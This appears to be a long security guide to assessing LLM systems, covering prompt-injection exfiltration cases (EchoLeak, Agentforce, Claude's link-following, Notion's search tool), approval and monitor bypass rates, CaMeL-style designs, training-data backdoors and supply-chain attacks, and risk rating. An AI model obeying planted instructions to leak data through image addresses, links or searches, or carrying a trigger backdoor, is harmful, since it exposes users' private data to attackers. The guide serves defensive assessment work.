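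Others doubt that a useful agent can give up any of the three properties. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, reproduced by the site frontpage, one participant argued that the value of LLMs lies in having all three and leaving the work to run in the background. Another expected that people asked to supervise such agents would approve everything. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be difficult to fit into the rule, especially background processes where approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI agents will eventually be able to do the supervising.

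Property A is also harder to remove than the inbox example suggests. When someone in the same discussion asked whether a company's own customer database counts as trusted, Willison answered that it doesn't if outsiders can add entries, for instance through a web form. By that standard, most business systems that hold text from customers have property A, which leaves a choice between limiting access and limiting actions.

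Starting a new session doesn't help either if the agent saved the attacker's text in its memory or a shared file. A participant suggested that once an agent has read untrusted input, everything it writes afterwards should be treated as untrusted too. This is a sensible rule for an assessor, though the untrusted label spreads quickly through a system where agents share files.

Ayzenberg describes the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection, and says that meeting it doesn't make an agent secure enough. The rule works well for sorting agents, because those with all three properties need a closer look first. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that the agents companies are already deploying often have all three.

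### When nothing can leave the system

According to the OWASP AI Exchange, indirect prompt injection remains theoretical, and an organisation does not have to treat it, if the organisation's only concern is that sensitive data might leak and the system has no way to send data to an attacker.

Suppose a company has an assistant that searches confidential research notes. It has no tools, and it shows its answers as plain text to the employee who asked. A supplier hides an instruction in a PDF, and the model follows it. The worst the model can do with the notes is show them to an employee who is already allowed to read them, so the hidden instruction can't leak them to anyone without access.

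This conclusion no longer holds if any of several facts change. The assistant might ignore the notes' permissions and show the employee a file they couldn't open. Employees might paste answers into a document that the supplier can see. The attacker could be a colleague with an ordinary account, who only has to move the data to a shared folder. Or the company might care about more than leakage, because a planted instruction could make the assistant misreport a test result that somebody might rely on.

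The reasoning is sound, but it's hard to establish that both conditions hold, and easy to assume so without checking. For example, showing that the system can't send email isn't enough to show that it can't send data. An assessor who relies on this reasoning should write down the evidence for each condition and reopen the decision when someone adds a tool, a data source or a new way to display answers.

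### Sending channels that reviewers overlook

Every request for a web page or image contains an address, which the receiving server can log. If a manipulated model can put data into the address, the attacker only has to read the server's log to get the data. The request delivers the data even if the server returns an error.

**Images.** When an answer contains an image from another server, the user's browser normally requests it without asking. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security showed that they could use such requests to take sales contacts from Salesforce's Agentforce. They planted their instructions through a web form for new enquiries. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but it had let one of those domains expire, and the researchers bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could generate.

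Images in a message can leak data even when the recipient already has access to everything in it. In May 2026, according to Willison, researchers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Opening the email loaded images from outside servers, and the image addresses could contain download links for the user's files, so those servers could receive the links.

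**Links and page requests.** A link can also leak private data if a user clicks on it, and an agent that browses may follow it without any click. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by limiting Claude's page-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a site could offer a link for each letter of the alphabet and have Claude spell out private details through the sequence of pages it visited. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

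The search tool in Notion's agents accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. In September 2025 a researcher used hidden text in a PDF to make an agent "search" for an address that contained a client list. A reviewer who classed search as read-only would have missed that it could also send data out.

**Approved destinations.** Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. In PromptArmor's attack, the agent uploaded the user's files to Anthropic's domain, but into the attacker's account. Antigravity's default list included a public service for recording incoming requests. For each approved domain, the assessor should ask whether a stranger could open an account there or read data sent to it.

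The organisation's own logs are also worth checking, because error reports and usage records often go to an outside monitoring service and may contain the model's output.

A team can test these channels without planting any instructions. A team member signs in as an ordinary user and asks the assistant to show an image from a server the team controls, with an invented word in the image's address. If the word appears in that server's log, images are a channel for sending data out. The same test works for links, searches, emails, calendar invitations and every tool that takes a web address. The test uses no real data, so only the invented word is sent.

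### EchoLeak, from email to data theft

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined several of these weaknesses. Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats, and the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could take data from it by sending the employee an email. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Aim Security published its findings in June 2025.

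| Question | Answer for Copilot | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders influence what the model reads? | Yes. Anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched the mailbox | Outside email and confidential files could enter the same prompt |
| Can the content hide instructions? | Yes. The email read like ordinary advice to its recipient, who didn't have to open it | Nobody checked the email before Copilot read it |
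| Will the model follow them? | Yes | Microsoft's filter for injections didn't recognise the wording |
| What could the system then do? | Put data the employee could access into the address of an image, which the browser requested automatically | A link filter missed one way of writing links, and the approved domains included a Microsoft service that passed requests on to other servers |

The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question on a subject that the email also covered. Copilot used the employee's own permissions, so the data could leave the company even though the access controls on individual files worked as intended.

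Finding wording that passed the first filter and a link format that passed the second took specialist knowledge. An assessor without that knowledge could still have noticed that a stranger's email and a confidential file could end up in the same prompt, and that displaying the answer could cause a request to another server. Those two facts justify blocking outside images, even if no one has found a way past the filters.

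### Limits that don't depend on the model

Better filters and training lower the chance that the model obeys. The limits below still apply if it does, because ordinary software enforces them.

**Narrow permissions.** The retailer's assistant can access every customer's orders but needs only one customer's at a time. The application can take the customer's identity from the ticket and block lookups of anyone else's orders, even if the model attempts them. It has to verify that identity first, since an email's sender can be forged. OWASP AI Exchange recommends credentials that are valid only for the current task, and warns that developers tend to leave access control to the model by writing it into the prompt. A manipulated model can ignore a system prompt instruction such as "Only look up this customer's orders". For coding agents, Willison suggests that any keys the agent can reach should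 belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key can't cost much.

The software should deny tool calls by default, allowing only those that someone has specifically approved. A list of forbidden actions fails when the model finds an unlisted way to do the same thing, as happened with Antigravity's private files. The rule should also cover the details of each call. A refund tool might be allowed to refund up to £20, and only to the card used for the order, while a tracking tool should accept only a parcel number.

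In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests ChatGPT can make and so blocks many of the ways data could leave. OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep planted instructions out of the content ChatGPT processes, and that these can still make an answer wrong. Willison approves of the design because fixed rules enforce the limits, rather than an AI model that an attacker could also manipulate. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't fully protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief says the mode is meant for people at elevated risk, because it makes some features less useful or unavailable.

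Agents that have to browse or send messages can't work without network access. They need a short list of allowed destinations, and somebody has to review that list as described above.

### What human approval is worth

The usual advice for an agent that needs all three properties is to have a person approve its actions. This works only if the person reads what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of a coding agent's requests to run commands. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

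In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but the rate dropped to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, auto mode, the automatic safety check that Rehberger later attacked. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, and one would expect it from anyone who has just clicked "approve" many times in a row.

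Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had missed. Requiring both checks would have blocked 943 (89.6%), a very small improvement for a lot of extra work. Willison points out that auto mode still let 11% through. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it at first missed 12% of attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Auto mode is probably better than a tired reviewer, but it sets no fixed limit on the damage because it is another model making a judgement.

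Requiring approval also reduces output. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, although the most productive developers may have been the keenest to try it. People therefore have a reason to loosen the controls, and many do. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. An assessor who reads "a person approves every action" in a design document should ask to see the settings.

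Approval seems to work better when requests are rare and each one matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of that gap may exist because plans are wrong more often, but it does suggest that people read them. The retailer could let an agent look up parcels freely and ask for approval before a refund. The application, not the model, should write the request and show the amount, the recipient and the exact data to be sent, because an attacker who manipulates the model can also control any description it writes. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

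### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more thorough solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. In a dual-model design, that model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a second model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as labelled values, so the first model can use "the order number from the email" without reading any of the email.

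Suppose an employee of the retailer asks the system to draft a reply to a customer's email about a late sofa. The first model plans the steps: find the order number, look up the parcel and draft a reply. The second model extracts the number from the email, and the software checks that it has eight digits. An instruction in the email to issue a refund does not affect the plan, because the first model never received the email.

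The attacker can still choose the values. The email might contain another customer's order number, which would pass the check because it has eight digits. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by tracking where each value came from. A model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. The policy could block sending data from a private file to an address that came from an email. Willison welcomed the design after years of "alarmingly little progress".

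On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The gap is likely to be larger in work where the right steps depend on the content the agent reads, as when someone tells an assistant to "do whatever this email asks". Someone also has to write and update the policies CaMeL enforces. Even with CaMeL in place, a planted sentence can still make a summary false.

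These designs are for people who build applications. A company that buys a finished assistant can't add one, but it can ask the supplier which model reads outside content, whether that model can ever pass free text to the model that chooses actions, and what software checks the values passed between them. Any free text that gets through can carry an attacker's instructions.

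## Checking for threats that need no planted instructions

An attacker can also harm an AI system without getting the model to follow any instructions. A spammer can reword an email until the filter lets it through, and a competitor can copy a model by collecting its answers. Few systems face every threat of this kind, so the assessor starts by finding out which apply. The OWASP AI Exchange publishes a decision tree for this, and a project's owner can answer most of its questions without knowing how the model works.

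### The questions that decide which threats apply

The first question in the tree is whether the model is generative, as LLMs are, because generative models are open to prompt injection. The questions below cover the other threats.

| Question | Threats to consider | What rules them out |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | Poisoned training data if the organisation does, a poisoned model if a supplier does | Nothing, but the answer decides who has to prevent it |
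| Who runs the model? | Tampering with the live model | If a supplier runs it, this becomes a question for the supplier |
| Does the model classify things, for example as spam or fraud? | Evasion | Nobody who can influence the input gains from a wrong answer |
| Did the organisation train the model on sensitive data? | Disclosure in answers, model inversion, membership inference | The data is public. For membership inference, it is enough that being in the data reveals nothing sensitive |
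| Is the organisation's own model valuable, or worth fooling? | Theft by querying | The model is already public |
| Is the input sensitive? | Leaked input | Prompts contain nothing confidential, including in retrieved documents |
| Does the output reach a browser or another program? | Malicious code in the output | People see the output as plain text, and no program interprets it |
| None, because this always applies | Resource exhaustion | Nothing |

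A threat can apply in theory and still not matter, so the assessor asks what harm each threat left on the list could do in this case. This step is meant to avoid a problem the guide mentions, that many organisations had protections against threats that made no difference to them.

The furniture retailer's support assistant uses a rented LLM, so most questions about training go to the supplier. Suppose the retailer has also trained its own small model to judge refund claims, using years of past claims that staff had marked as honest or fraudulent. Customers describe the damage and attach a photo, and the model either approves the refund or sends the claim to a person. This model is far simpler than an LLM, but more of the threats in the table apply to it.

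### Evasion and who gains from a wrong answer

In an evasion attack, someone changes the data a model judges so that the model gets it wrong. A classifier learns a boundary between categories from examples, and the attacker looks for a small change that moves an input across that boundary. For instance, a spammer might replace a few words the filter associates with spam and still advertise the same product.

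Spammers have good reason to try evasion because they write the whole input, earn money when the filter fails, and can try again at almost no cost. OWASP AI Exchange contrasts this with a model that diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. Patients want the right diagnosis, and they can do little to change the picture other than paint their skin. But someone who blames a restaurant's food for a skin disease might fake the disease to get compensation. Before ruling out evasion, the assessor should therefore ask what each person who can influence the input would gain from a wrong answer.

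The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. OWASP estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals typically needs thousands of queries, and one who knows everything about them needs roughly a tenth as many. With a limit of one query a minute per account, an attack of 10,000 queries would take about a week, though someone with 20 accounts could finish in just over eight hours. The retailer already has a limit, because every refund claim needs a real order.

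Rate limits don't help if the attacker has a similar model to practise on, because the attacker can find a working change in private and send it to the real system once. If the retailer built its claims model from a well-known public one, it should assume this is possible.

Some suppliers offer detectors that flag unusual inputs. According to OWASP, these are often ineffective against evasion because attackers design their inputs to look normal. Limiting the loss from a wrong answer is usually simpler. The retailer could have a person check every claim above £200, whatever the model's output.

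### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* distinguishes sabotage, which makes the model fail on ordinary inputs, from a backdoor, which affects only inputs containing a particular trigger. Ordinary testing has a good chance of revealing sabotage but will probably miss a backdoor, because testers don't know the trigger. Reading the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) doesn't help find a backdoor either.

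If the retailer retrains its claims model every month on recent claims, an attacker can corrupt the training data without breaking into a database, because customers write part of that data. A fraudster could submit many small, believable claims that all mention the same unusual detail. Once the model associates that detail with honest customers, the fraudster includes it in a claim for an expensive sofa. This is easier if the retailer automatically labels every paid claim as honest, because the model's mistakes then become training examples.

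An assessor needs no machine learning knowledge to check for tampering with training data. They can ask who can add training examples, who labels them, and whether anyone reviews them before the next training run. If the organisation trains no models, it has no training data of its own to check and can put these questions to its supplier.

A system that retrieves documents has a similar weakness even if nobody trains it. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* gives the example of a customer who sends a support request containing an invented returns policy. An agent saves a summary in a shared knowledge store, and other agents then quote the policy to customers until someone removes the entry. The entry contains no planted instructions, so a scanner looking for them would miss it. The organisation therefore depends on the same checks of write access and authorship as for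 a retrieval index.

### How few documents poisoning takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that, to poison a model, an attacker must control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, models trained on more text would be harder to poison. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

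Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to reach the 0.1% that earlier researchers had assumed.

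Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They also fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

These results have limits. Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, so the study doesn't show how many planted web pages would get past a developer's selection and filtering. Further training on only clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, though by different amounts in different runs.

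The study is still a good reason to raise the estimated likelihood of poisoning and to reject the argument that a supplier's training set is too big to poison. It also casts some doubt on the OWASP AI Exchange control of adding more training data to outweigh the poisoned part. That may work against sabotage, but mixing clean data in with the poisoned documents did little to weaken these backdoors.

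Spot checks are weak protection too. Suppose 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, and a reviewer reads 200 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the poisoned ones is

(1 − 0.0025)²⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

and a reviewer who does come across one may not recognise it. Restricting who can add examples, and recording who added each one, is more reliable.

### Poisoned models and malicious packages

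An organisation that uses someone else's model inherits any problems introduced earlier. Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses data poisoning as a supply-chain risk. A customer can't inspect a hosted model for backdoors, so it has to rely on the supplier's assurances and on limiting what the model can do.

A downloaded model file could contain malicious code, a backdoor, or both, and each needs its own check. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Others, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of them. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking the format, comparing the file's checksum with the publisher's, scanning the file for commands before anyone opens it, and running it first in an isolated environment while watching for network activity. A security team can do most of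 this, but a clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor in the model's parameters, because such a backdoor contains no code.

The software around a model is at least as exposed. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that many applications use to send requests to different model providers. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code that stole passwords, access keys and cloud credentials. The code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, and in 1.82.8 it also ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

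The package had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to the Mozilla.ai blog article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. That figure covers all versions, so it doesn't show how many people installed the malicious ones. Underhill (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems*, reports that the malicious code targeted both development and live systems. Trend Micro attributes the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, which had earlier compromised two security tools, Trivy and Checkmarx KICS, to steal credentials.

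Nothing in this attack depended on how a model works, so a security team can check for it in the usual way.

1. List the packages on every machine that builds or runs the AI system, including developers' laptops, and compare the versions with published warnings.
2. Install only fixed versions whose checksums someone has recorded. The Mozilla.ai article warns that a published package can differ from its source code, so a review of the source isn't enough.
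3. If a machine ever had a malicious version, replace every credential it could reach. Uninstalling the package doesn't make stolen keys useless.

The LiteLLM case raises the estimated likelihood of malicious packages, but it isn't evidence about model files. Checking model files is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

An attacker could also replace or alter a good model after the organisation has approved it. No Starch Press' *AI Threats* notes that training often happens in research environments with weaker protection than live systems, so the file may be at risk before it is deployed. *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, from the SANS Institute, gives the example of a system in which one agent checks the others' responses. An attacker who tampers with that agent can let inappropriate responses through without touching the rest. The assessor can list who has write access to the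 model files and prompts, and compare the checksum of the running model with the one recorded at approval. A match shows that the file has not changed since approval, but not that it was clean when it was approved.

### What a model can reveal about its training data

**Disclosure in answers.** A generative model may repeat parts of the data it was trained on. If the retailer fine-tuned its assistant on old support tickets, the assistant might include one customer's phone number in a reply to another. OWASP points out that once data is in a model, the original access rights no longer apply. The safest rule is to train a model only on data that all its users are allowed to see.

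An output filter can catch some of these leaks, but it may fail when the answer appears on screen a few words at a time. If a phone number is split between two pieces, the filter may not detect it in either one. A tester can check for this by splitting the same text in many different ways and running each version through the filter. The result should always match the filter's output for the whole text.

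**Model inversion.** An attacker repeatedly adjusts an input to raise the model's confidence until the input resembles something from the training data. With a model that recognises employees' faces, this could produce a rough picture of one of them. The attack typically takes thousands of queries, so rate limits help. Hiding or rounding the confidence scores also helps. If the training data is already public, the attack exposes nothing new and the assessor can close the item.

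In a **membership inference** attack, the attacker already has someone's details and wants to know whether that person was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the person was in the data. The attack may take only one query per person, which makes rate limits much less useful, and some versions work without confidence scores.

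Membership inference matters only where membership itself is sensitive. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a model trained on the histories of criminals, where being in the data means that someone is a convicted or suspected criminal. Being in the retailer's data shows only that a person once claimed a refund, which is not very sensitive. Membership would be sensitive if the retailer trained a model only on confirmed fraudsters.

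A model that memorises individual examples leaks more through both inversion and membership inference. Choosing a smaller model can reduce the leakage, but a specialist has to measure how much a particular model has memorised.

### Copying a model by querying it

Someone with access to a model can send it many inputs, record the answers, and train a new model on the pairs. The copy may be good enough to compete with the original, even though it won't be exact. The number of queries needed depends on how varied the inputs are, so a model that sorts claims into two groups should be much easier to copy than a general-purpose LLM.

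A fraudster with a copy of the retailer's claims model could practise evading it as often as they liked, without needing a real order each time. The model may therefore be worth stealing even if no competitor wants it and the retailer doesn't think of it as valuable property. This is why OWASP includes models that attackers would benefit from fooling, as well as those worth selling. If the model is already public, nobody needs to steal it this way.

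If customers have a legitimate reason to send large numbers of varied queries, it is hard to stop someone from copying the model. Logs can show accounts whose queries cover the possible inputs unusually thoroughly, but someone has to investigate, because a customer testing the service would look much the same. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden marker that helps them prove a model is theirs. Watermarks work better for identifying a stolen model file than a copy trained on the model's answers.

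### Leaked input, unsafe output and large bills

**Leaked input.** Prompts can leak from logs, network connections or a supplier's systems. The assessor should read complete logged prompts, which also contain any retrieved documents, to judge how sensitive they are. The assessor should then trace every copy, including any the system sends to outside services.

Stored embeddings count as copies too. OWASP AI Exchange cites research that recovered about 50% to 70% of the words from sentence embeddings, and up to 92% of short texts exactly. If embeddings leak, the organisation should treat the original text as exposed rather than rate the incident as minor. This can affect whether data protection law requires it to notify the regulator.

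**Malicious code in the output.** If a web page displays a model's answer without treating it as plain text, a script in the answer can run in the reader's browser. Commands in the answer can also run if a program passes it to a database or command line. The attacker may be a customer who includes a script in a message that the assistant quotes to staff. Developers prevent scripts from running in the browser with output encoding, which makes the browser display code as ordinary characters.

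The assessor can safely check whether the page interprets HTML in the assistant's output by asking the assistant to repeat a word inside HTML bold tags. If the tags appear on screen as typed, the page is probably encoding its output. If the word appears in bold, the page is interpreting at least some HTML, and a web security tester should find out what else it accepts.

**Resource exhaustion.** Running a model takes computing time or money, which anyone who can send it requests can waste. If a long request costs 5p, a script that sends ten a second costs the organisation £1,800 an hour. Attackers can also design inputs that take unusually long to process. Limits on input length, requests per user and processing time help. A cap on total spending limits the bill, but an attacker can use up the budget and shut the service down for everyone, so the organisation also needs limits for individual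 users.

### When to bring in a machine learning specialist

OWASP assigns each control to either information security staff or AI engineers. Information security staff handle access control, rate limits, monitoring and output encoding, while AI engineers handle making a model harder to fool or less likely to memorise training data. The assessment can be divided between them in much the same way.

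| Threat | What a non-specialist can settle | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Who gains, what they can change, how many tries they get | How small a change fools the model |
| Poisoned training data | Who can add, change or label examples | Whether a suspicious data set would create a backdoor |
| Poisoned or altered model | Origin, checksum, file format, write access | Whether odd behaviour comes from a backdoor |
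| Leaked training data | Whether the data or membership is sensitive, who can query the model | How much the model has memorised |
| Theft by querying | Whether the model is public, who can query it and how often | Whether a pattern of queries amounts to copying |
| Leaked input, malicious output, resource exhaustion | Nearly everything | Detectors for inputs designed to be slow |

A non-specialist can close an item without help when a fact rules out the threat, for example that the training data is public or that nobody would gain from fooling the classifier. They can also close it if conventional controls leave only a small potential harm. The file should record the fact that justified closing the item and the evidence for it, because that fact may stop being true. For example, a model that staff use internally might later go on a public website, where many more people can query it.

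It is worth hiring a specialist in any of these situations.

- A classifier makes decisions that are worth money to the people who supply its input, and nobody checks those decisions.
- The organisation trains on data that outsiders can influence, and a backdoor could do serious harm.
- People outside the organisation can query a model that it trained on sensitive data.
- Somebody wants to drop another protection because a developer says that the model resists evasion, poisoning or memorisation.
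- The organisation depends on a model of doubtful origin and can't replace it.

As with injection tests, the specialist needs a goal specific to this system, such as measuring how often a claimant can get a false claim approved within ten tries.

If no specialist is available, the team can assume that a determined person can fool the classifier and that anyone who can query the model can recover its training data, just as it assumed the worst about planted instructions. The retailer could then require staff approval for expensive refunds and remove customers' names from the claims before training. Both steps reduce the harm without requiring the team to measure how well the model resists an attack.

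## Rating the risks and deciding what to do, with a worked assessment

After answering the questions, an assessor has a list of ways the system could cause harm, usually more than the organisation can deal with at once. Rating the risks puts the list in order. Someone with the authority then decides what to do about each one.

### Likelihood times impact

The usual method is to estimate how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, then combine the two. Many organisations take this from the risk management standard ISO 31000, and OWASP AI Exchange describes the same steps. For likelihood, OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering who has access, what attackers would gain, what skills and money they need, how many of them there are, whether they might get caught, how susceptible the system is, and what incidents have already happened. Impact covers direct losses and later ones, such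 as fines or a damaged reputation. The results usually go on a heat map, a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other.

NIST's guide to risk assessments divides likelihood into the chance that somebody tries an attack and the chance that an attempt causes harm. This split suits AI systems because an injection test gives evidence only about whether an attempt would work. The assessor rates each chance from very low to very high and combines the ratings using a table. For example, a moderate chance of an attempt and a low chance that it does harm give a low overall likelihood.

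NIST describes these scores as judgements based on evidence and experience, not statistics. Its scale for accidents includes frequencies ("moderate" means one to ten times a year), but its scale for attacks has only descriptions such as "somewhat likely".

### Letting impact set the priority

Microsoft's 2026 advice is that multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't work for systems that operate on a massive scale. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million interactions and has a billion interactions a day:

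1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day

If an assessor multiplies likelihood by impact, a "one in a million" threat gets a low score, which people may take as a reason to skip it. Microsoft recommends setting priority by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. Every threat gets a response plan, even if it is unlikely. A person can review rare but severe failures, but frequent ones need an automatic control because few teams could handle 1,000 cases a day by hand.

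Part of this problem comes from the choice of units. "One in a million interactions" and "1,000 a day" describe the same system, and multiplying the impact by the daily figure would give a sensible answer. But this doesn't work when nobody knows the likelihood. Attacks depend on what people decide to do, so an estimate of their likelihood could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Impact is easier to establish because it depends on permissions and limits that an assessor can check. This is a good reason to give impact more weight than likelihood when outsiders might attack a system, even a small one.

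David C equates the worst case for a model that can use tools with giving the attacker those tools directly. Microsoft's severity scale for AI vulnerabilities likewise rates a prompt injection by its result. The vulnerability is critical if an attacker could steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating also depends on how easy the attack is.

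### What a heat map can hide

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that grids of likelihood and impact can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a grid treats anything below 10% a year as low likelihood and 10% to 50% as moderate, and counts all losses between £10,000 and £100,000 as moderate impact. An 11% annual chance of losing £11,000 (an expected loss of £1,210 a year) then gets a higher rating than a 9% annual chance of losing £95,000 (an expected loss of £8,550 a year).

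Cox also found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, as is often the case in security, grids can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Different people may give opposite ratings to the same risk, so each rating needs a sentence explaining it.

On NIST's ten-point scale, "very low" is 0 and "very high" is 10, so an organisation that multiplied likelihood by impact would give a catastrophic but highly unlikely attack a score of zero. NIST lets each organisation decide how to combine its scores.

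Multiplying still works well for accidents in a small internal tool. Suppose staff use an assistant to summarise 50 meetings a week, and one summary in 500 has a wrong date that takes half an hour to sort out. That is about five mistakes and two and a half hours a year, too little to need a long discussion. At 200 requests per working day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about once in 20 years. The method works here because the team knows how often people use the tool, the worst result is minor, and nobody would cause the failure on purpose.

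### Reduce, transfer, avoid or accept

OWASP AI Exchange gives four options for dealing with a risk.

Reducing it means adding controls that lower the likelihood or the impact. The guide advises starting with the highest risks and the cheapest controls.

Transferring a risk means having someone else bear some of the loss, for example through insurance or a contract with a supplier, but this doesn't help the customers whose data leaked. The guide also lists transfer learning and federated learning under this option, apparently by mistake, since both are ways of training a model and don't shift losses to anyone else.

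Avoiding a risk means changing the plan to remove it, for instance by keeping AI away from highly sensitive records. Accepting a risk means bearing the possible loss without further action, which makes sense when treating it would cost more than the harm.

It is hard to compare controls before anyone has built them. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, attempt it for a hospital assistant, using part of CVSS, a common system for scoring software vulnerabilities. In their model, an attacker needs a way into the conversation, such as a stolen login or an infected computer, and then has to inject a malicious prompt. A higher score means an easier attack. The attacker can choose the easiest way in but has to complete both stages, so

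score for the whole attack = min(easiest way in, injection)

Without controls, the score is 3.89. Securing only one of the five ways in helps little, because the attacker can use another. Securing all five lowers the score to 1.62, while using only measures against the injection lowers it to 2.22. Combining all these measures and adding human approval, which has the highest of the study's four cost levels, still gives a score of 1.62. The score doesn't fall further because getting in was already the harder stage for the attacker.

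Looking for the stage that limits the attacker is useful, but these numbers need care. In the model, even an indirect injection requires one of the five ways in, whereas a stranger can reach many assistants just by sending an email. The model also assumes that marking outside text as data makes an attack difficult, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat such markings more than 95% of the time. Finally, the comparison keeps impact constant, so a cap on what the system can pay out wouldn't improve the score. Many of the attacks scored 7.5 out of 10 overall before any controls, and Nagaraja and Bahsi warn against treating equal scores as equal risks.

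### Who can accept the remaining risk

Some risk always remains, which Microsoft calls an expected property of AI systems rather than a failure of engineering. According to NIST, the system's owner or programme manager decides on controls together with the owners of the business process. The assessor and the developers can recommend accepting a risk, but the person who accepts it should be responsible for the money or data at stake and have the authority to accept a loss of that size.

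Whoever accepts a risk has to know what they are accepting. David C wants risk owners to understand that prompt injection will remain a residual risk whatever product they buy. The written record should therefore describe the worst outcome in plain words, the limits meant to contain it, the evidence that those limits work, and the date the acceptance expires. It belongs in the organisation's existing risk register, next to the risk's owner, treatment and status.

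### When the task should not use an LLM

Microsoft advises teams to decide early what a system must never do. If they can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, they should rethink it rather than accept the risk by default.

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that reads a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the organisation would give the stranger. If the task can't work under that rule, the assessor should look for a limit that ordinary software can enforce. If no such limit would prevent an unacceptable outcome, or if the limit would remove the point of using a model, the assessor should conclude that the task should not use an LLM. Often this applies to only one step, which a person or a conventional program can do instead.

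### The invoice assistant

The following system and its figures are invented. A furniture retailer wants an assistant for its accounts team. Suppliers and one-off tradespeople email their invoices to a shared address. The assistant, a hosted LLM, would read each email and attachment, search the company's files for the matching order and contract, write a summary for a clerk, and draft the payment.

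The first plan also had the assistant change a supplier's bank details whenever the supplier emailed new ones. The assessor advised against using an LLM for this, because one false change would divert every later payment meant for that supplier, and staff can handle the few genuine changes by phoning a number they already have. The finance director agreed. Payments to regular suppliers now go only to the account on record, but payments to tradespeople still use the account on the invoice.

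The ratings depend on these assumptions:

- 100 invoices arrive each working day. Twelve are for more than £2,000, and the other 88 add up to about £35,000.
- The bank allows payments of up to £250,000 a day.
- The retailer treats a loss above £100,000 as high impact, £10,000 to £100,000 as moderate, and less than that as low. It treats a leak of supplier contracts as high impact because they show its negotiated prices.
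- Staff compare payments with the bank statement every morning.

The team ran the tests on a copy of the system before launch.

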